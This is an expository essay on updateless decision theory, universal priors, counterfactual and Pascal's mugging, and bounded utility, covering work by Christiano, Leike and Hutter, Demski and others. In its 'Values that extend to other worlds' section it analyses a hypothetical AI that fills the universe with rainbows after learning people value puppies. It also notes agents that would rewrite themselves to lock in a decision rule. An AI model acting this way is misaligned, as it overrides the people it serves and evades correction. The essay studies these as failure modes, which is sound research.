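Some difficulties remain even if we reject the universal prior. Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) derives contradictions from simple assumptions about preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any assignment of probabilities to outcomes. The argument doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function.

Suppose an agent would give up one happy day for an even chance of three (and otherwise nothing), three days for an even chance of nine, nine for an even chance of 27, and so on forever. Suppose also that replacing every prize in a lottery with something better always makes the lottery better, even if it has infinitely many prizes. Christiano calls this principle Dominance. Now consider a lottery with these chances:

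1/2 of nothing, 1/4 of one day, 1/8 of three days, 1/16 of nine days, and so on.

If we replace "nothing" with an even chance of one day, "one day" with an even chance of three, and so on for every other prize, each replacement is an improvement, so the new lottery should be better. But the new lottery gives one day with probability 1/4 (half of 1/2) and three days with probability 1/8 (half of 1/4), and the failed tosses add up to a 1/2 chance of nothing. This is the same as the original lottery, so the agent prefers the lottery to itself.

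If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a weaker principle is enough for a contradiction. The principle is that a mixture of lotteries that are all better than nothing is better than nothing, and the same holds for worse. Suppose a lottery has prizes worth 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. If the prizes are grouped in pairs from the start, the first pair contributes 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4 to the expected value, the second contributes 9/8 − 27/16 = −9/16, and every later pair is also negative, so the lottery is worse than nothing. But if the first prize stands alone and the rest are paired, the groups contribute 1/2, then −3/4 + 9/8 = 3/8, then −27/16 + 81/32 = 27/32, and every later group is also positive, so the same lottery is better than nothing. A UDT agent's comparison of paying with refusing can have this form if rewards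 for payers and rewards for refusers keep overtaking each other.

Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to give up unbounded utility, while admitting that people may not be free to choose what they care about. An agent could instead treat all infinitely good lotteries as incomparable, but it would then see no benefit in an extra dollar in every possible world. For someone committed to unbounded utility, Christiano finds it more appealing to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty.

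Scott Garrabrant replied, under Christiano's post, that unbounded utility is harmless if very good and very bad events are unlikely enough. The contradictions arise only with lotteries that have infinitely many prizes, and an agent might never face one whose expected utility diverges. This is a good defence of UDT when the prior is specified. Nesov's problem has two worlds and two finite payoffs, so an agent with unbounded utility can still calculate that paying Omega is worth $4,950. Garrabrant also observed that the defence fails for the universal prior, because that prior gives weight to a program that picks a target at random and then searches for an outcome at least that good. With a suitable choice of targets, this is a lottery with infinite expected utility.

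Other readers suggested allowing only lotteries with finitely many prizes. Christiano doubts that this is workable and gives the example of his parents deciding how to raise him. Each decision he later faced might have had finitely many outcomes, but his parents' choices affected how he would act in every such decision, and there might be infinitely many of them. A UDT agent is in much the same position as the parents, since it chooses its responses to every possible observation at once.

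Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, argues that it is premature to bound utility just because some sums diverge. He proposes a less drastic fix, which is to compare infinite expectations using the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of many sizes. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2^n units if the first heads is on toss n. Each result contributes 1 to the expected utility, so the total is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, to which Ord gives the infinite value ω. A half chance of the gamble is worth ω/2, and the gamble plus one unit is worth ω + 1. An agent can therefore prefer a larger payoff even when all its options have infinite value.

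The method is less useful for sums whose running totals alternate between positive and negative. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on. The hyperreal value is either ω/2 + 1/2 or −ω/2, depending on an arbitrary choice in constructing the hyperreals, and Ord accepts that it is indeterminate whether the sum is positive. If the case for paying a mugger alternates like this when the agent counts larger and larger rewards, hyperreal values won't settle whether to pay. Christiano's first result also still applies, so an agent that ranks lotteries by hyperreal value and has unbounded utility must sometimes violate Dominance.

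### Finite sums and the choice of machine

Bounded rewards make every expected utility finite, but the universal prior can still fail to determine which policy is best, because its weights depend on the machine that runs the programs. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount that keeps their total finite. They found that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, a suitable choice of machine can make all policies optimal at once.

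Suppose an agent makes only one choice in its life, whether to pay a mugger. On an ordinary machine, program p describes a world where paying earns a reward of 1 and refusing earns 0. Suppose a new machine reads one extra bit at the start of each program. If the bit is 0, the machine runs the rest of the program as usual. If the bit is 1, it runs the rest with the agent's action swapped, so the world responds to paying as if the agent had refused, and vice versa. The new machine therefore has two versions of p, 0p and 1p. They have equal weight because they are equally long, but 0p rewards paying and 1p rewards refusing.

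Every other world has a twin of this kind, so paying and refusing have the same expected reward. For an agent that makes m choices between two actions, the new machine reads m extra bits, one for each choice, and swaps the two actions wherever the bit is 1. Whatever the agent does, the 2^m settings of these bits turn its actions into every possible sequence exactly once. Its actions therefore have no effect on the probability of anything it might observe, and every policy is optimal. The construction also works with more than two actions.

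Leike and Hutter call this the indifference prior. It has the exact symmetry between muggers and anti-muggers that the cancellation argument depends on, but it also cancels the ordinary consequences of every action. Each world in which handing over $5 leaves the agent $5 poorer is matched by an equally likely world in which keeping the money does. The agent therefore has no reason to pay the mugger, but it also has no reason to eat or to avoid walking into traffic.

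Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural. All of its programs are longer than m bits, and the result fails if the agent lives for more than m steps. One could try to exclude such machines by requiring that each machine be able to imitate an ordinary one with a short translation program. The indifference machine needs m extra bits to do this, which is a million bits for an agent that makes a million choices.

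That test does not exclude their other construction, the dogmatic prior, which can be built around any policy that a program can compute, including one that pays every mugger. This prior puts most of its weight on a world that looks entirely ordinary as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives the agent a reward of 0 forever after its first deviation. The remaining weight goes to an ordinary universal prior. If that is 1 per cent of the total, deviating can earn at most about 1 per cent of the maximum reward, so the agent sticks to the policy as long as it expects to earn more than that by following it. A different dogmatic prior would make it refuse every mugger just as firmly. The machine that defines a dogmatic prior with this 1 per cent weighting needs only about seven extra bits to imitate an ordinary machine.

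A short translation is also short only relative to the machine chosen as the standard, so the test doesn't settle which machine to use. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to find a natural machine based on how easily machines imitate one another, which failed because the averages he needed do not exist. They also show that leaving out the weights doesn't avoid the problem. One could then reject only those policies that do worse than some rival in at least one world and better in none, but this rule rejects nothing, because for any two policies that behave differently, there is a computable world that rewards the first and punishes the second.

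Even with the machine fixed, the agent must decide how to treat programs that stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. At each step, the safe action earns 1, while the risky one has an even chance of earning 2 or ending the output. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. If the agent treats the end of the output as death, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. Another common approach is to ignore the missing output and scale up the remaining probabilities until they add to 1. Always taking the risk is then worth 2, which is more than playing safe.

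### How far observation can correct the prior

Universal priors built on different machines converge in their predictions, but this does not guarantee good choices. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI is sure to learn only the value of the policy it follows, and may never learn how much reward other actions would have produced.

While an agent with the dogmatic prior follows the prescribed policy, the punishing world and the ordinary prior make identical predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights. If the punishing world starts with 99 per cent of the weight, it still has 99 per cent after a billion steps. If an updating agent deviated once by accident and still received a reward, it would learn that it was not in the punishing world. Designers can therefore make the agent explore deliberately, but Leike and Hutter warn that a thorough explorer must try actions that it already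 believes are very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

Under the indifference prior, even exploration doesn't help. Suppose the agent has pressed a green button a thousand times and won each time, and has pressed a red one a thousand times and lost each time. An ordinary learner would press green, but this agent still thinks both buttons are equally good, because the bit that decides whether the machine swaps the agent's next action is independent of all the earlier bits. The agent can learn to predict some of what it will see, but it will never learn that its actions make a difference.

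A UDT agent with either prior does no better, because it acts like an updating agent in worlds that respond only to the agent's actual actions. If it deviated by accident and wasn't punished, it too would start acting on the ordinary prior.

The two agents act differently when a world responds to the agent's policy. For example, a world might have no mugger but contain a predictor that rewards anyone who would have paid one. A suitable choice of machine can give such worlds 99 per cent of the prior weight. An updating agent drops them once its observations rule them out, but a UDT agent still gives them that weight, so it would keep paying known frauds even after a lifetime in an ordinary world.

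## Influence from worlds the agent knows it is not in

An agent that has to learn what kind of world it is in needs a broad prior, which will include many worlds it is not in. Demski argues in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that a broad prior harms UDT more than it harms an updating agent, because UDT never discards those worlds.

### Lizard World

Suppose an agent's prior gives half its weight to Earth, where Omega plays its usual game, and half to Lizard World. The lizards value updating for its own sake. They work out the agent's whole policy and give it R dollars if the policy matches what an updating agent would do. They make an exception for their own offer, because an updating agent on Earth would ignore a reward in Lizard World.

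A policy of paying Omega earns $4,950 on average on Earth and nothing in Lizard World, so it is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475. A policy of refusing earns nothing on Earth and R dollars in Lizard World, so it is worth 0.5 × R. A UDT agent therefore refuses to pay Omega whenever R is more than $4,950.

Evidence doesn't change the value the agent assigned to each policy at the start, even if it has lived on Earth for decades and is as sure as anyone can be that there are no lizards. If R is $10,000, the agent passes up a very good bet on Earth for a reward it knows it will never receive.

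Giving Lizard World less weight only raises the value of R at which the agent refuses. If Lizard World has weight p and Earth has the rest, the agent refuses when R exceeds 4,950 × (1 − p)/p. If p is one in a million, this threshold is about $4.95 billion.

The lizards affect the decision in the same way as Nomega, but they are harder to dismiss as too complicated. Demski points out that a description of them need not mention Omega or even Earth, because they reward a general way of behaving. He adds that if the lizards had to divide a limited reward across the agent's behaviour in many worlds, they could offer little for its behaviour on Earth. But they could avoid this problem by giving the whole reward only to agents that refuse every counterfactual mugging in every world.

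Demski also asks how a real agent would come to have a prior that matches Nesov's problem. More plausibly, the agent has existed for some time, learned a lot about the world, and now has strong evidence that it is facing Omega. UDT then recommends paying only if nothing else in the original prior affects the decision, which Demski thinks is unlikely when the prior is broad.

### Odd gods in an updating agent's prior

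Wei Dai came up with the example of the god who rewards people after death for never eating apples. He used it to ask whether Demski had found a problem with UDT or just with bad priors. A reasonable prior would presumably give such gods very little weight, and Dai asked why that wouldn't protect a UDT agent too.

Demski agreed that updating agents have this problem but thought that UDT "has it significantly worse". In his view, an updating agent has three defences against strange hypotheses, and none of them helps a UDT agent against the lizards.

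| Defence | How it helps an updating agent | Why it doesn't help UDT |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A hypothesis loses weight when it predicts the agent's observations badly | Only the original weight counts |
| A preference for simplicity | Complicated gods start with little weight, and simpler ones should gain weight only when there is good evidence for them | Lizard worlds may be simple enough to keep a substantial weight |
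| Feedback on the agent's estimates | A trainer can correct the agent when it expects too much from avoiding apples | Feedback leaves the original weight of the lizards unchanged |

Evidence can quickly reduce the weight an updating agent gives a hypothesis. Suppose a hypothesis gives each day's events half the probability that ordinary physics gives them. After 100 days, the agent has reduced the hypothesis's weight relative to physics by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. A UDT agent still gives the hypothesis its full prior weight because it doesn't update.

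However, this defence fails against the god Dai described, who never intervenes before death. A world with that god looks exactly like a world without one, so no observation is evidence against it, just as no observation was evidence against the punishing world in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. An updating agent therefore has only the other two defences. Demski's comparison still holds, because a UDT agent has to worry about every god that fits its observations and also all the gods and lizards that don't.

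Under the universal prior, the worlds an agent knows it is not in can have far more weight than the worlds that match its observations. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the agent has seen is 1,000 bits long. The worlds that match its observations then have a total weight of roughly 2^−1,000, while a Lizard World with a 500-bit program has a weight of 2^−500. The effects on Earth of the agent's response to what it has seen count only in proportion to the first weight. As the agent observes more, reproducing its observations takes a longer program, so the first weight falls while Lizard World's weight stays the same. The lizards can therefore gain more influence over a UDT agent with this prior as it learns more about Earth.

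Dai doubted that the difficulty had much to do with learning. He saw it as the unsolved philosophical problem of working out what priors are and what they should contain. Demski accepted that the two problems are closely related. The original proposal for "open-minded" updatelessness, by Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a third contributor, allows for Dai's view. Under this proposal, the agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of a new possibility or changes its mind about how to choose priors, but not every time it makes an observation.

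### Opposite lizards

One reader objected that the lizards matter only if they outweigh anti-lizards, which penalise the behaviour that the lizards reward. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case. He now claimed only that, unless someone designs a broad prior to avoid the problem, other worlds will probably influence a UDT agent in many situations more than its knowledge of its own world does.

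The weaker claim is still serious because, as with Nomega and MetaOmega, a slight imbalance can be enough to decide what the agent does.

Another reply, in the LessWrong discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, appeals to limited computing power. An agent can't think about every world, so it should start with those that are likely and easy to analyse. Lizards in a world like ours also have limited computing power and probably won't use it on us. Lizards with vastly more computing power could model us, but we couldn't model them, so they would gain nothing by trying to influence us with rewards.

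This is sensible advice for a real agent, but it doesn't fully answer Demski. His lizards value updating for its own sake, so they may reward it even if nobody on Earth can foresee the reward. And an agent that leaves out worlds because they take too much computation to analyse has in effect switched to a narrower prior, based partly on computing requirements, so it is no longer choosing the best policy by its original prior.

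### Repeated mugging on one coin

Demski's essay opens with a simpler case. Omega asks you for $100 because its coin landed tails, and you pay. A week later it asks again for $100, based on the same toss, and explains that it will return every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought you $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that you would pay on tails.

A UDT agent never stops paying, because by its prior each week's payment adds the usual $4,950 to the value of its policy, however many weeks have passed. (Demski has the agent give less weight to later weeks so that the total stays finite, but each payment is still worthwhile.) After two years, the agent has paid $10,400 because of a toss whose result it learned on the first day.

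Demski expects many readers to feel foolish about still giving up money by the hundredth week. Those who don't may feel foolish if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, because it is harder to keep giving up money for a world in which arithmetic came out differently.

Several readers did not share this unease. UDT's behaviour seemed fine to Dai. Another reader expected to live for 50 more years and still liked the bet, which at one visit a week would cost $260,000 on tails and bring in $26 million on heads. A third said that Omega might as well come once and ask for a recurring payment. A fourth was willing to keep paying forever when the bet depended on the coin, but leaned towards never paying when it depended on the digit of pi. Demski later admitted that the example persuades only people who already share his intuition, and that Lizard World illustrates the point better.

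The third reader seems right that repetition adds little to the argument. The agent learns nothing relevant after the first visit, so anyone who would stop paying in week 100 needs a reason that did not already apply in week one. Running short of money would be one, but Demski assumes that the agent can afford to pay. The example does show that no amount of time or evidence makes a UDT agent stop caring about the heads world.

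### Two ways to make UDT learn

Demski considers two conditions that would make UDT eventually respond to facts. Let P₀ be the original prior and Pₙ the result of updating it on the agent's first n observations.

An agent satisfies "learning-UDT" if, for every n, there is a time after which all its decisions are the ones UDT would make with Pₙ as its prior. Since this includes the original prior, P₀, the agent must eventually do what UDT recommends under both P₀ and each updated prior, which is possible only if those recommendations eventually agree.

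In the examples above, P₀ and the updated priors never agree. In the repeated mugging, P₀ recommends paying forever, while any prior updated on the result of the toss recommends refusing. With Lizard World in the prior, P₀ recommends refusing Omega even on future tosses, while a prior updated on plenty of evidence about Earth recommends paying. An agent can therefore satisfy learning-UDT and still follow classic UDT only if its original prior limits how much other worlds can depend on its behaviour, so learning-UDT gives up some of the prior's breadth. In the essay's dialogue, an imaginary critic objects that this is advice to be deluded unless reality has the same limits, and Demski concedes for the sake of argument that reality allows both Lizard World and the endless mugging.

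"Eventual learning" instead changes what the agent does. At time t, the agent applies UDT with the beliefs it had at an earlier time f(t), which increases without limit. Its beliefs always lag behind its observations, but it eventually updates on every observation.

Suppose the agent always uses its beliefs from a year ago. It then pays Omega $5,200 over the first year of the repeated mugging, and stops when its year-old beliefs include the fact that the coin landed tails. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent can go on paying, because its year-old beliefs don't include the latest result. Once the agent has been on Earth long enough, its year-old beliefs give Lizard World almost no weight.

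The drawback is that the agent is inconsistent over time. In the first week, it can foresee that it will stop paying after a year, and by its first-week beliefs, each payment it will refuse is worth $4,950. It would therefore like to bind itself to keep paying, or rewrite itself as an agent that never updates. Demski replies that nobody has proved that a UDT agent would keep its own decision rule either, and he suspects that one with a broad prior would change it. He doesn't claim that rationality requires eventual learning, and uses the idea mainly to show how UDT can fail to learn.

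It is an open problem whether some rich prior would let classic UDT learn in this way and still pay in ordinary counterfactual muggings. The LessWrong contributor Diffractor has made some progress on it. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)* separates the effects of an action into its ordinary effects on the future, its effects on the past (through predictions, for example) and its effects on other branches, and adds a correction for mistakes the agent expects its later self to make. All but the first are expressed using an "influence measure", which is how much the agent's action in one situation changes the probability of what happens in another.

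Diffractor proposes limiting the total influence that the agent's actions in all situations can have on any one event to at most 1. If there are a million situations, the average influence of each is then at most one in a million. Roughly, the agent then acts on local consequences whenever the probability of its present situation is greater than its influence elsewhere. A world that punishes the agent severely for any deviation at any time would violate the limit. The protection is incomplete, because an agent in a situation to which its prior assigned a very low probability might keep deferring to other worlds forever.

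### Disagreement about a general cure

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on these questions, doubts that a general solution exists. An agent that lets new information change its actions gives others a way to exploit it, and one that doesn't may never correct its early mistakes. Soto thinks we can't tell in advance, for every possible environment, which information is safe to act on. He would rather study which kinds of learning are safe for people in the actual world.

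The game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses, shows the risks of both waiting and committing early. A driver who waits to see what the other does will always swerve for an opponent who has committed to driving straight. But if both commit early, each believing that the other will probably give way, they crash. A UDT agent uses its prior to choose between waiting and committing, so a bad prior can lead it to make a disastrous commitment.

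Demski's answer was that the agent should accept Omega's repeated offer only some of the time, so that it gets part of the benefit without sacrificing too much in any branch. Soto replied that this just divides the decisions into two groups, and that in each decision the agent still has to choose between using the information and keeping the advantage of not using it. Demski saw no conflict between this and his own view, which was about repeated situations.

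Yudkowsky objected to the idea that updatelessness involves being afraid of information. He argued that a UDT agent learns by reacting to new information in the way its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant. In his view, a rational agent should end up worse off for learning something only if another agent perversely accepts a loss to punish it for learning.

Soto agreed that a UDT agent can make its actions depend on what it finds out, but he worried that the prior determines when they should, and that agents with different priors may differ on this and fail to coordinate. Lizard World supports this worry about the prior. The agent there isn't afraid of learning that it is on Earth, and once it does, it takes exactly the action its prior implies for that case. The lizards are not perverse in Yudkowsky's sense, because they get something they value.

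Vanessa Kosoy accepts that no agent can both learn and be perfectly updateless. She compares this problem to irreversible mistakes. An agent can avoid a deadly trap only by relying on its prior, since it can't learn from falling in, and the same caution will make it miss some real opportunities. Kosoy works on infra-Bayesianism, in which a set of probability distributions replaces a single one and policies are evaluated by their worst-case performance. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), she said that infra-Bayesianism handles counterfactual mugging and many similar problems in a fully mathematical way.

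Kosoy proposes a compromise in which an agent relies on its prior for physical facts but learns about logical ones. This suggests that the agent should eventually stop paying Omega when the bet depends on a digit of pi. She believes her formal version of the condition implies something like eventual learning, but has not yet proved it.

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, objects to how much UDT relies on its prior. Wyeth argues that UDT gives up the safeguard that reasonable priors converge as evidence comes in. If UDT goes back to a time before the agent existed, it uses a prior with no information about the universe. If it also sets aside what the agent has learned about mathematics, one early arithmetic mistake could leave the agent with a bad strategy forever.

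Wyeth suggests that an agent should choose its policy using everything it knows now. An agent that had lived on Earth for years would then ignore the lizards and commit to paying Omega on future tosses. It would still refuse to pay in Nesov's original problem, where the coin has already landed. Wyeth admits that the proposal has many of UDT's problems if the agent can rewrite itself as soon as it is created, when it still knows almost nothing.

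### Values that extend to other worlds

The same difficulty arises when an agent is unsure what it should value. In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski imagines that people are about to build a very capable AI and have narrowed human values down to two possibilities, puppies and rainbows, which they consider equally likely. The AI will be able to tell which is right within three seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, but filling it with puppies is worth only 90 if people value puppies, because puppies are harder to make.

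The obvious plan is to find out what people value and then produce it. Whether UDT follows this plan depends on whether each set of values applies only to the world where it is correct or also to the other world.

| Policy | Each set of values covers its own world | Each set of values covers both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people in that world value | 95 | 95 |
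| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the first column, the AI earns 100 in the rainbow world and 90 in the puppy world by making what people value, for an average of 95. It never updates its prior, but it responds to what it observes and does what its designers wanted.

In the second column, rainbows in the puppy world also count if the rainbow values are correct. Making rainbows everywhere therefore has an even chance of being worth 200, for an average of 100. Matching each world's values is still worth only 95, so the AI makes rainbows even after it has learned for certain that people value puppies.

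Diffractor discovered this effect and called such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". Demski points out that values can extend to a world that isn't real, because the real world can contain information about other worlds. Someone in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, and anyone who cares about patterns in abstract mathematics already cares about something beyond their surroundings. Beliefs can have the same effect, as in counterfactual mugging. If Omega creates or destroys puppies in the puppy world according to what the AI would do in the rainbow world, even an AI that cares only about real puppies has to take the rainbow world into account.

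With Demski's numbers, the values have to extend almost fully to the other world. Suppose that under each hypothesis, things in the other world count for a fraction s of what they would in its own. Always making rainbows is then worth 50 + 50s, which exceeds 95 only when s is above 0.9. But the threshold falls if rainbows are easier to make. If a universe of rainbows were worth 9,000 instead of 100, s would only need to exceed 0.01.

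The probability of the rainbow hypothesis can be small too. If it is q, and a universe of rainbows is worth r, the AI makes rainbows everywhere when

q × s × r > (1 − q) × 90.

Suppose both worlds count equally (s = 1), the chance that people value rainbows is one in a million, and r is a billion. The left side is 1,000 and the right side is just under 90, so the AI fills the puppy world with rainbows. An outcome it considered extremely unlikely determines its choice because that outcome would be so valuable, as in Pascal's mugging.

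Soto had raised this worry in an exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo thought it odd that UDT goes back to an earlier state of knowledge but keeps the agent's current values. He argued that if the agent goes back so far that it doesn't know who it is, it shouldn't know what it cares about either. He suggested that the agent should also go back to its earlier preferences, including those about how its values should change. Soto replied that an agent that treats everything it cares about as a guess at some unknown true value will get "Pascal's mugged by the world in which you care a lot about easy things".

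Ngo was willing to accept some muggings of this kind. He imagined two equally possible worlds, one where lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard, and one where the reverse is true. An agent that wants paperclips is in the lollipop world. Another agent, which wants lollipops, asks for all of the first agent's resources and explains that it had committed to handing over its own in the paperclip world on the same terms.

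Suppose each agent's resources can make 100 of the easy item or one of the hard item. If they don't trade, the paperclip agent makes one paperclip in the lollipop world and 100 in the other, for an average of 50.5. If they trade, it gets none in the lollipop world and 200 in the other, for an average of 100. UDT therefore recommends trading. Ngo thought this was reasonable, but he also thought it would be "nuts" to hand everything to an agent that wants to create pain just because pain turned out to be easier to create than pleasure.

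Soto answered that a pure maximiser of expected value will accept any such bet if its beliefs make the bet favourable. If some of these bets seem crazy, the framework probably leaves something out. The lollipop trade involves ordinary probabilities, so it is closer to Omega's offer and is not a Pascal's mugging. It becomes one when a very unlikely set of values is also extremely easy to satisfy. That depends on how the agent compares one set of values with another, and Ngo noted that there is no standard way to do this. For example, multiplying the rainbow scale by ten would make rainbows ten times as important without changing what a rainbow lover prefers.

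### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski could avoid the puppy problem by giving no weight to values that extend to other worlds, but he thinks real human values may extend to them. He prefers to treat the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation, so that a high payoff under one can't simply override the others.

His earlier essay gives a small example with Omega's coin. You have $500, and Omega will ask for $100 five times on the same toss. You choose the number of payments that maximises the product of your final wealth in the two branches, rather than the sum.

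| Payments | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best choice is to pay twice and then stop. This follows from John Nash's theory of bargaining, which selects the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no agreement. The example assumes that each branch would have nothing without an agreement. If each could keep its $500 instead, the tails branch would lose by making any payment, so it would never agree to one.

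*Geometric UDT* turns the idea into a general rule. The fallback is whatever an updating agent would do. For each hypothesis, the agent works out how much better a policy does than the fallback. Among the policies that do at least as well as the fallback under every hypothesis, it chooses the one with the highest product of these gains.

In the puppy problem, the fallback is to make in each world what the people there value. When both hypotheses cover both worlds, making more rainbows means making fewer puppies, so there is nothing to trade and neither hypothesis can improve on the fallback. By the original prior, the agent gets 95 units instead of 100, but people who value puppies no longer face a universe of rainbows.

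One reader thought the AI should accept the 100, because if both sets of values cover both worlds, it doesn't matter which world the AI is in, and it should make whichever takes fewer resources. Demski agreed that this would be right if an even mixture of puppies and rainbows were the best description of what people want. But if people have definite values and don't know what they are, he thinks the AI should serve those values, and that Geometric UDT serves them better "whatever they are".

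That is true only in comparison with an updating agent. If people turn out to value rainbows in both worlds, making rainbows everywhere is worth 200 and the bargain is worth only 100. Bargaining protects people from the worst result, but it is fair to ask why they should give up expected value for that protection when their own probabilities favour the gamble.

The rule doesn't get the agent to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging either. If Earth and Lizard World are separate hypotheses, the fallback on Earth is to refuse Omega, and the lizards reward refusal. Paying would leave the Lizard World hypothesis worse off, so the agent still refuses. The fallback does limit what the lizards can get the agent to do on Earth. If they rewarded agents for handing their savings to known frauds, the rule would forbid it, because the Earth hypothesis would end up worse off than with an updating agent.

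Demski also notes that the bargaining can fail when two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes. A gain for one is then always a loss for the other, so the product of the gains is always zero, and the agent has no reason to improve outcomes even for unrelated hypotheses. If every hypothesis has an opposite, no policy is better for some and worse for none. Lizards and anti-lizards of equal weight would cancel under ordinary UDT, but here they can stop the bargaining. Demski suggests that the agent might bargain only among a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes human values, but he has not worked out how to choose one.

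The outcome also depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. In a later essay, *Coherent Care*, Demski uses this to explain how a reasonable agent could refuse Omega. If all possible worlds belong to a single hypothesis, the agent adds up their values as usual and pays. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying would lose $100 under the tails hypothesis, so the agent refuses. On this account, an agent that refuses treats the result of the toss as a fact about what it values, because it wants money in the real world, not in some other one. Demski is not certain of the details.

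## Bounded utility and ignoring small probabilities

Bargaining between hypotheses limits how far one vast payoff can sway an updateless agent. A more direct remedy is to bound the agent's utility, so that no outcome has a value above some fixed finite limit and a mugger can't keep raising the stakes. Other proposals don't bound utility, but have the agent ignore very small probabilities or replace the requirement to maximise expected utility with a weaker one.

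### How a bound stops the mugger

Measure utility from the agent's present situation, and let B be the most that any outcome can add to it. An honest mugger's payoff is then worth at most B, however large a number he names. If the agent has heard the claim and the price is c, it pays only if

P(T | m) · B > c.

Suppose B is 10^12, the probability that the claim is true is 10^−20, and the price is 5. The agent can expect to gain at most 10^−8 by paying, so it refuses whether the mugger promises 10^30 happy days or 3↑↑↑↑3. A UDT agent also refuses, because it treats an isolated mugger just as an updating agent does.

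The bound protects the agents only when the probability is below c/B, which here is 5 × 10^−12. If the mugger's evidence raised the probability to one in a billion, the offer could be worth up to 1,000, and either agent might pay. Bostrom's Pascal puts the chance of delivery at one in 10 quadrillion and values his wallet at 1 util, so he is safe if his bound is below 10 quadrillion utils but can still lose the wallet if his bound is higher.

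A bounded agent doesn't have to stop caring about additional lives at some point. It might value n lives at

U(n) = n / (1 + n/B).

If B is 10^12, a thousand lives count as almost exactly 1,000, a trillion lives count as half a trillion, and 10^30 lives fall about a millionth of a unit short of the limit. More lives are always better, but beyond a few trillion, extra lives add only a little value.

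Yudkowsky's original mugger makes a threat, so the agent's utility function also needs a lower bound. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) find a lower bound especially hard to accept, because each additional year of misery seems no less bad than the one before.

It is also hard to choose a bound that is neither too high nor too low. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) quotes Bostrom's estimate that civilisation descended from ours might support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. An agent that valued lives in proportion to their number up to that point would value a 10^−20 chance of saving them all as much as saving 10^32 lives for certain, and would hand over its $5. A bound of 10^12 lives would prevent this, but an agent with that bound would value a future with 10^20 people almost as much as one with 10^52.

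### Bounded utility in UDT

Under UDT, the weights of all possible worlds add up to at most 1. If utility always lies between −B and B, then so does the expected utility of every policy, which removes the divergence in de Blanc's theorems. The agent's approximation also improves as it counts more programs, because the programs it has not yet reached can change a policy's expected utility by at most B times their total weight, which shrinks towards zero. Unless two policies tie exactly, the agent will rank them correctly if it calculates for long enough.

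Bounding utility also limits the influence of Nomega, the predictor that rewards people who would refuse to pay Omega. If Nomega takes k more bits to describe than Omega, it must offer a reward above 4,950 × 2^k to change the agent's decision. If B is 10^12, no reward is large enough once k reaches 28, though many different Nomegas together could still outweigh Omega.

Bounding utility does not remove Lizard World, though. When the lizards had a weight of one in a million, a reward of $4.95 billion was enough to make a UDT agent refuse Omega, well under the bound of 10^12. The bound makes the lizards harmless only when their weight falls below about five in a billion.

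Under the universal prior, the comparison can be far worse. In the earlier example, the worlds that matched the agent's observations had a total weight of about 2^−1,000, and Lizard World had a weight of 2^−500. Everything the agent could achieve on Earth by responding to those observations is then worth at most 10^12 × 2^−1,000, vastly less than the 2^−500 that a single unit of lizard reward is worth. The bound doesn't remove this advantage, because it limits payoffs and the advantage comes from Lizard World's weight. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior also controls an agent through weight rather than large payoffs, since the agent's rewards never exceed 1.

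### Caring about worlds by weight

Some supporters of UDT think the bound follows naturally from the theory. They argue that if each life is counted at the weight of the world that contains it, all possible worlds together can contain only a finite amount of human life. Value within a single world has diminishing returns, but an agent's effective concern for lives is still roughly proportional to their number.

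The weights alone do not make the total finite. Suppose there is one inhabited world for each program length k, with a weight of 2^−k, and compare different rates of population growth:

| Value of the k-bit world | Weighted value at k = 10 | Weighted value at k = 100 | Total over all k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(k/2) lives | 1/32 | About 9 × 10^−16 | About 2.4 |
| 2^k lives | 1 | 1 | Infinite |
| 4^k lives | 1,024 | About 1.3 × 10^30 | Infinite |
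| Any number of lives, valued at no more than 10^12 | At most 9.8 × 10^8 | At most 8 × 10^−19 | At most 10^12 |

A short program can specify 3↑↑↑3 people, so populations under the universal prior grow much faster than 2^k. The total is finite only because of a separate assumption of diminishing returns within each world.

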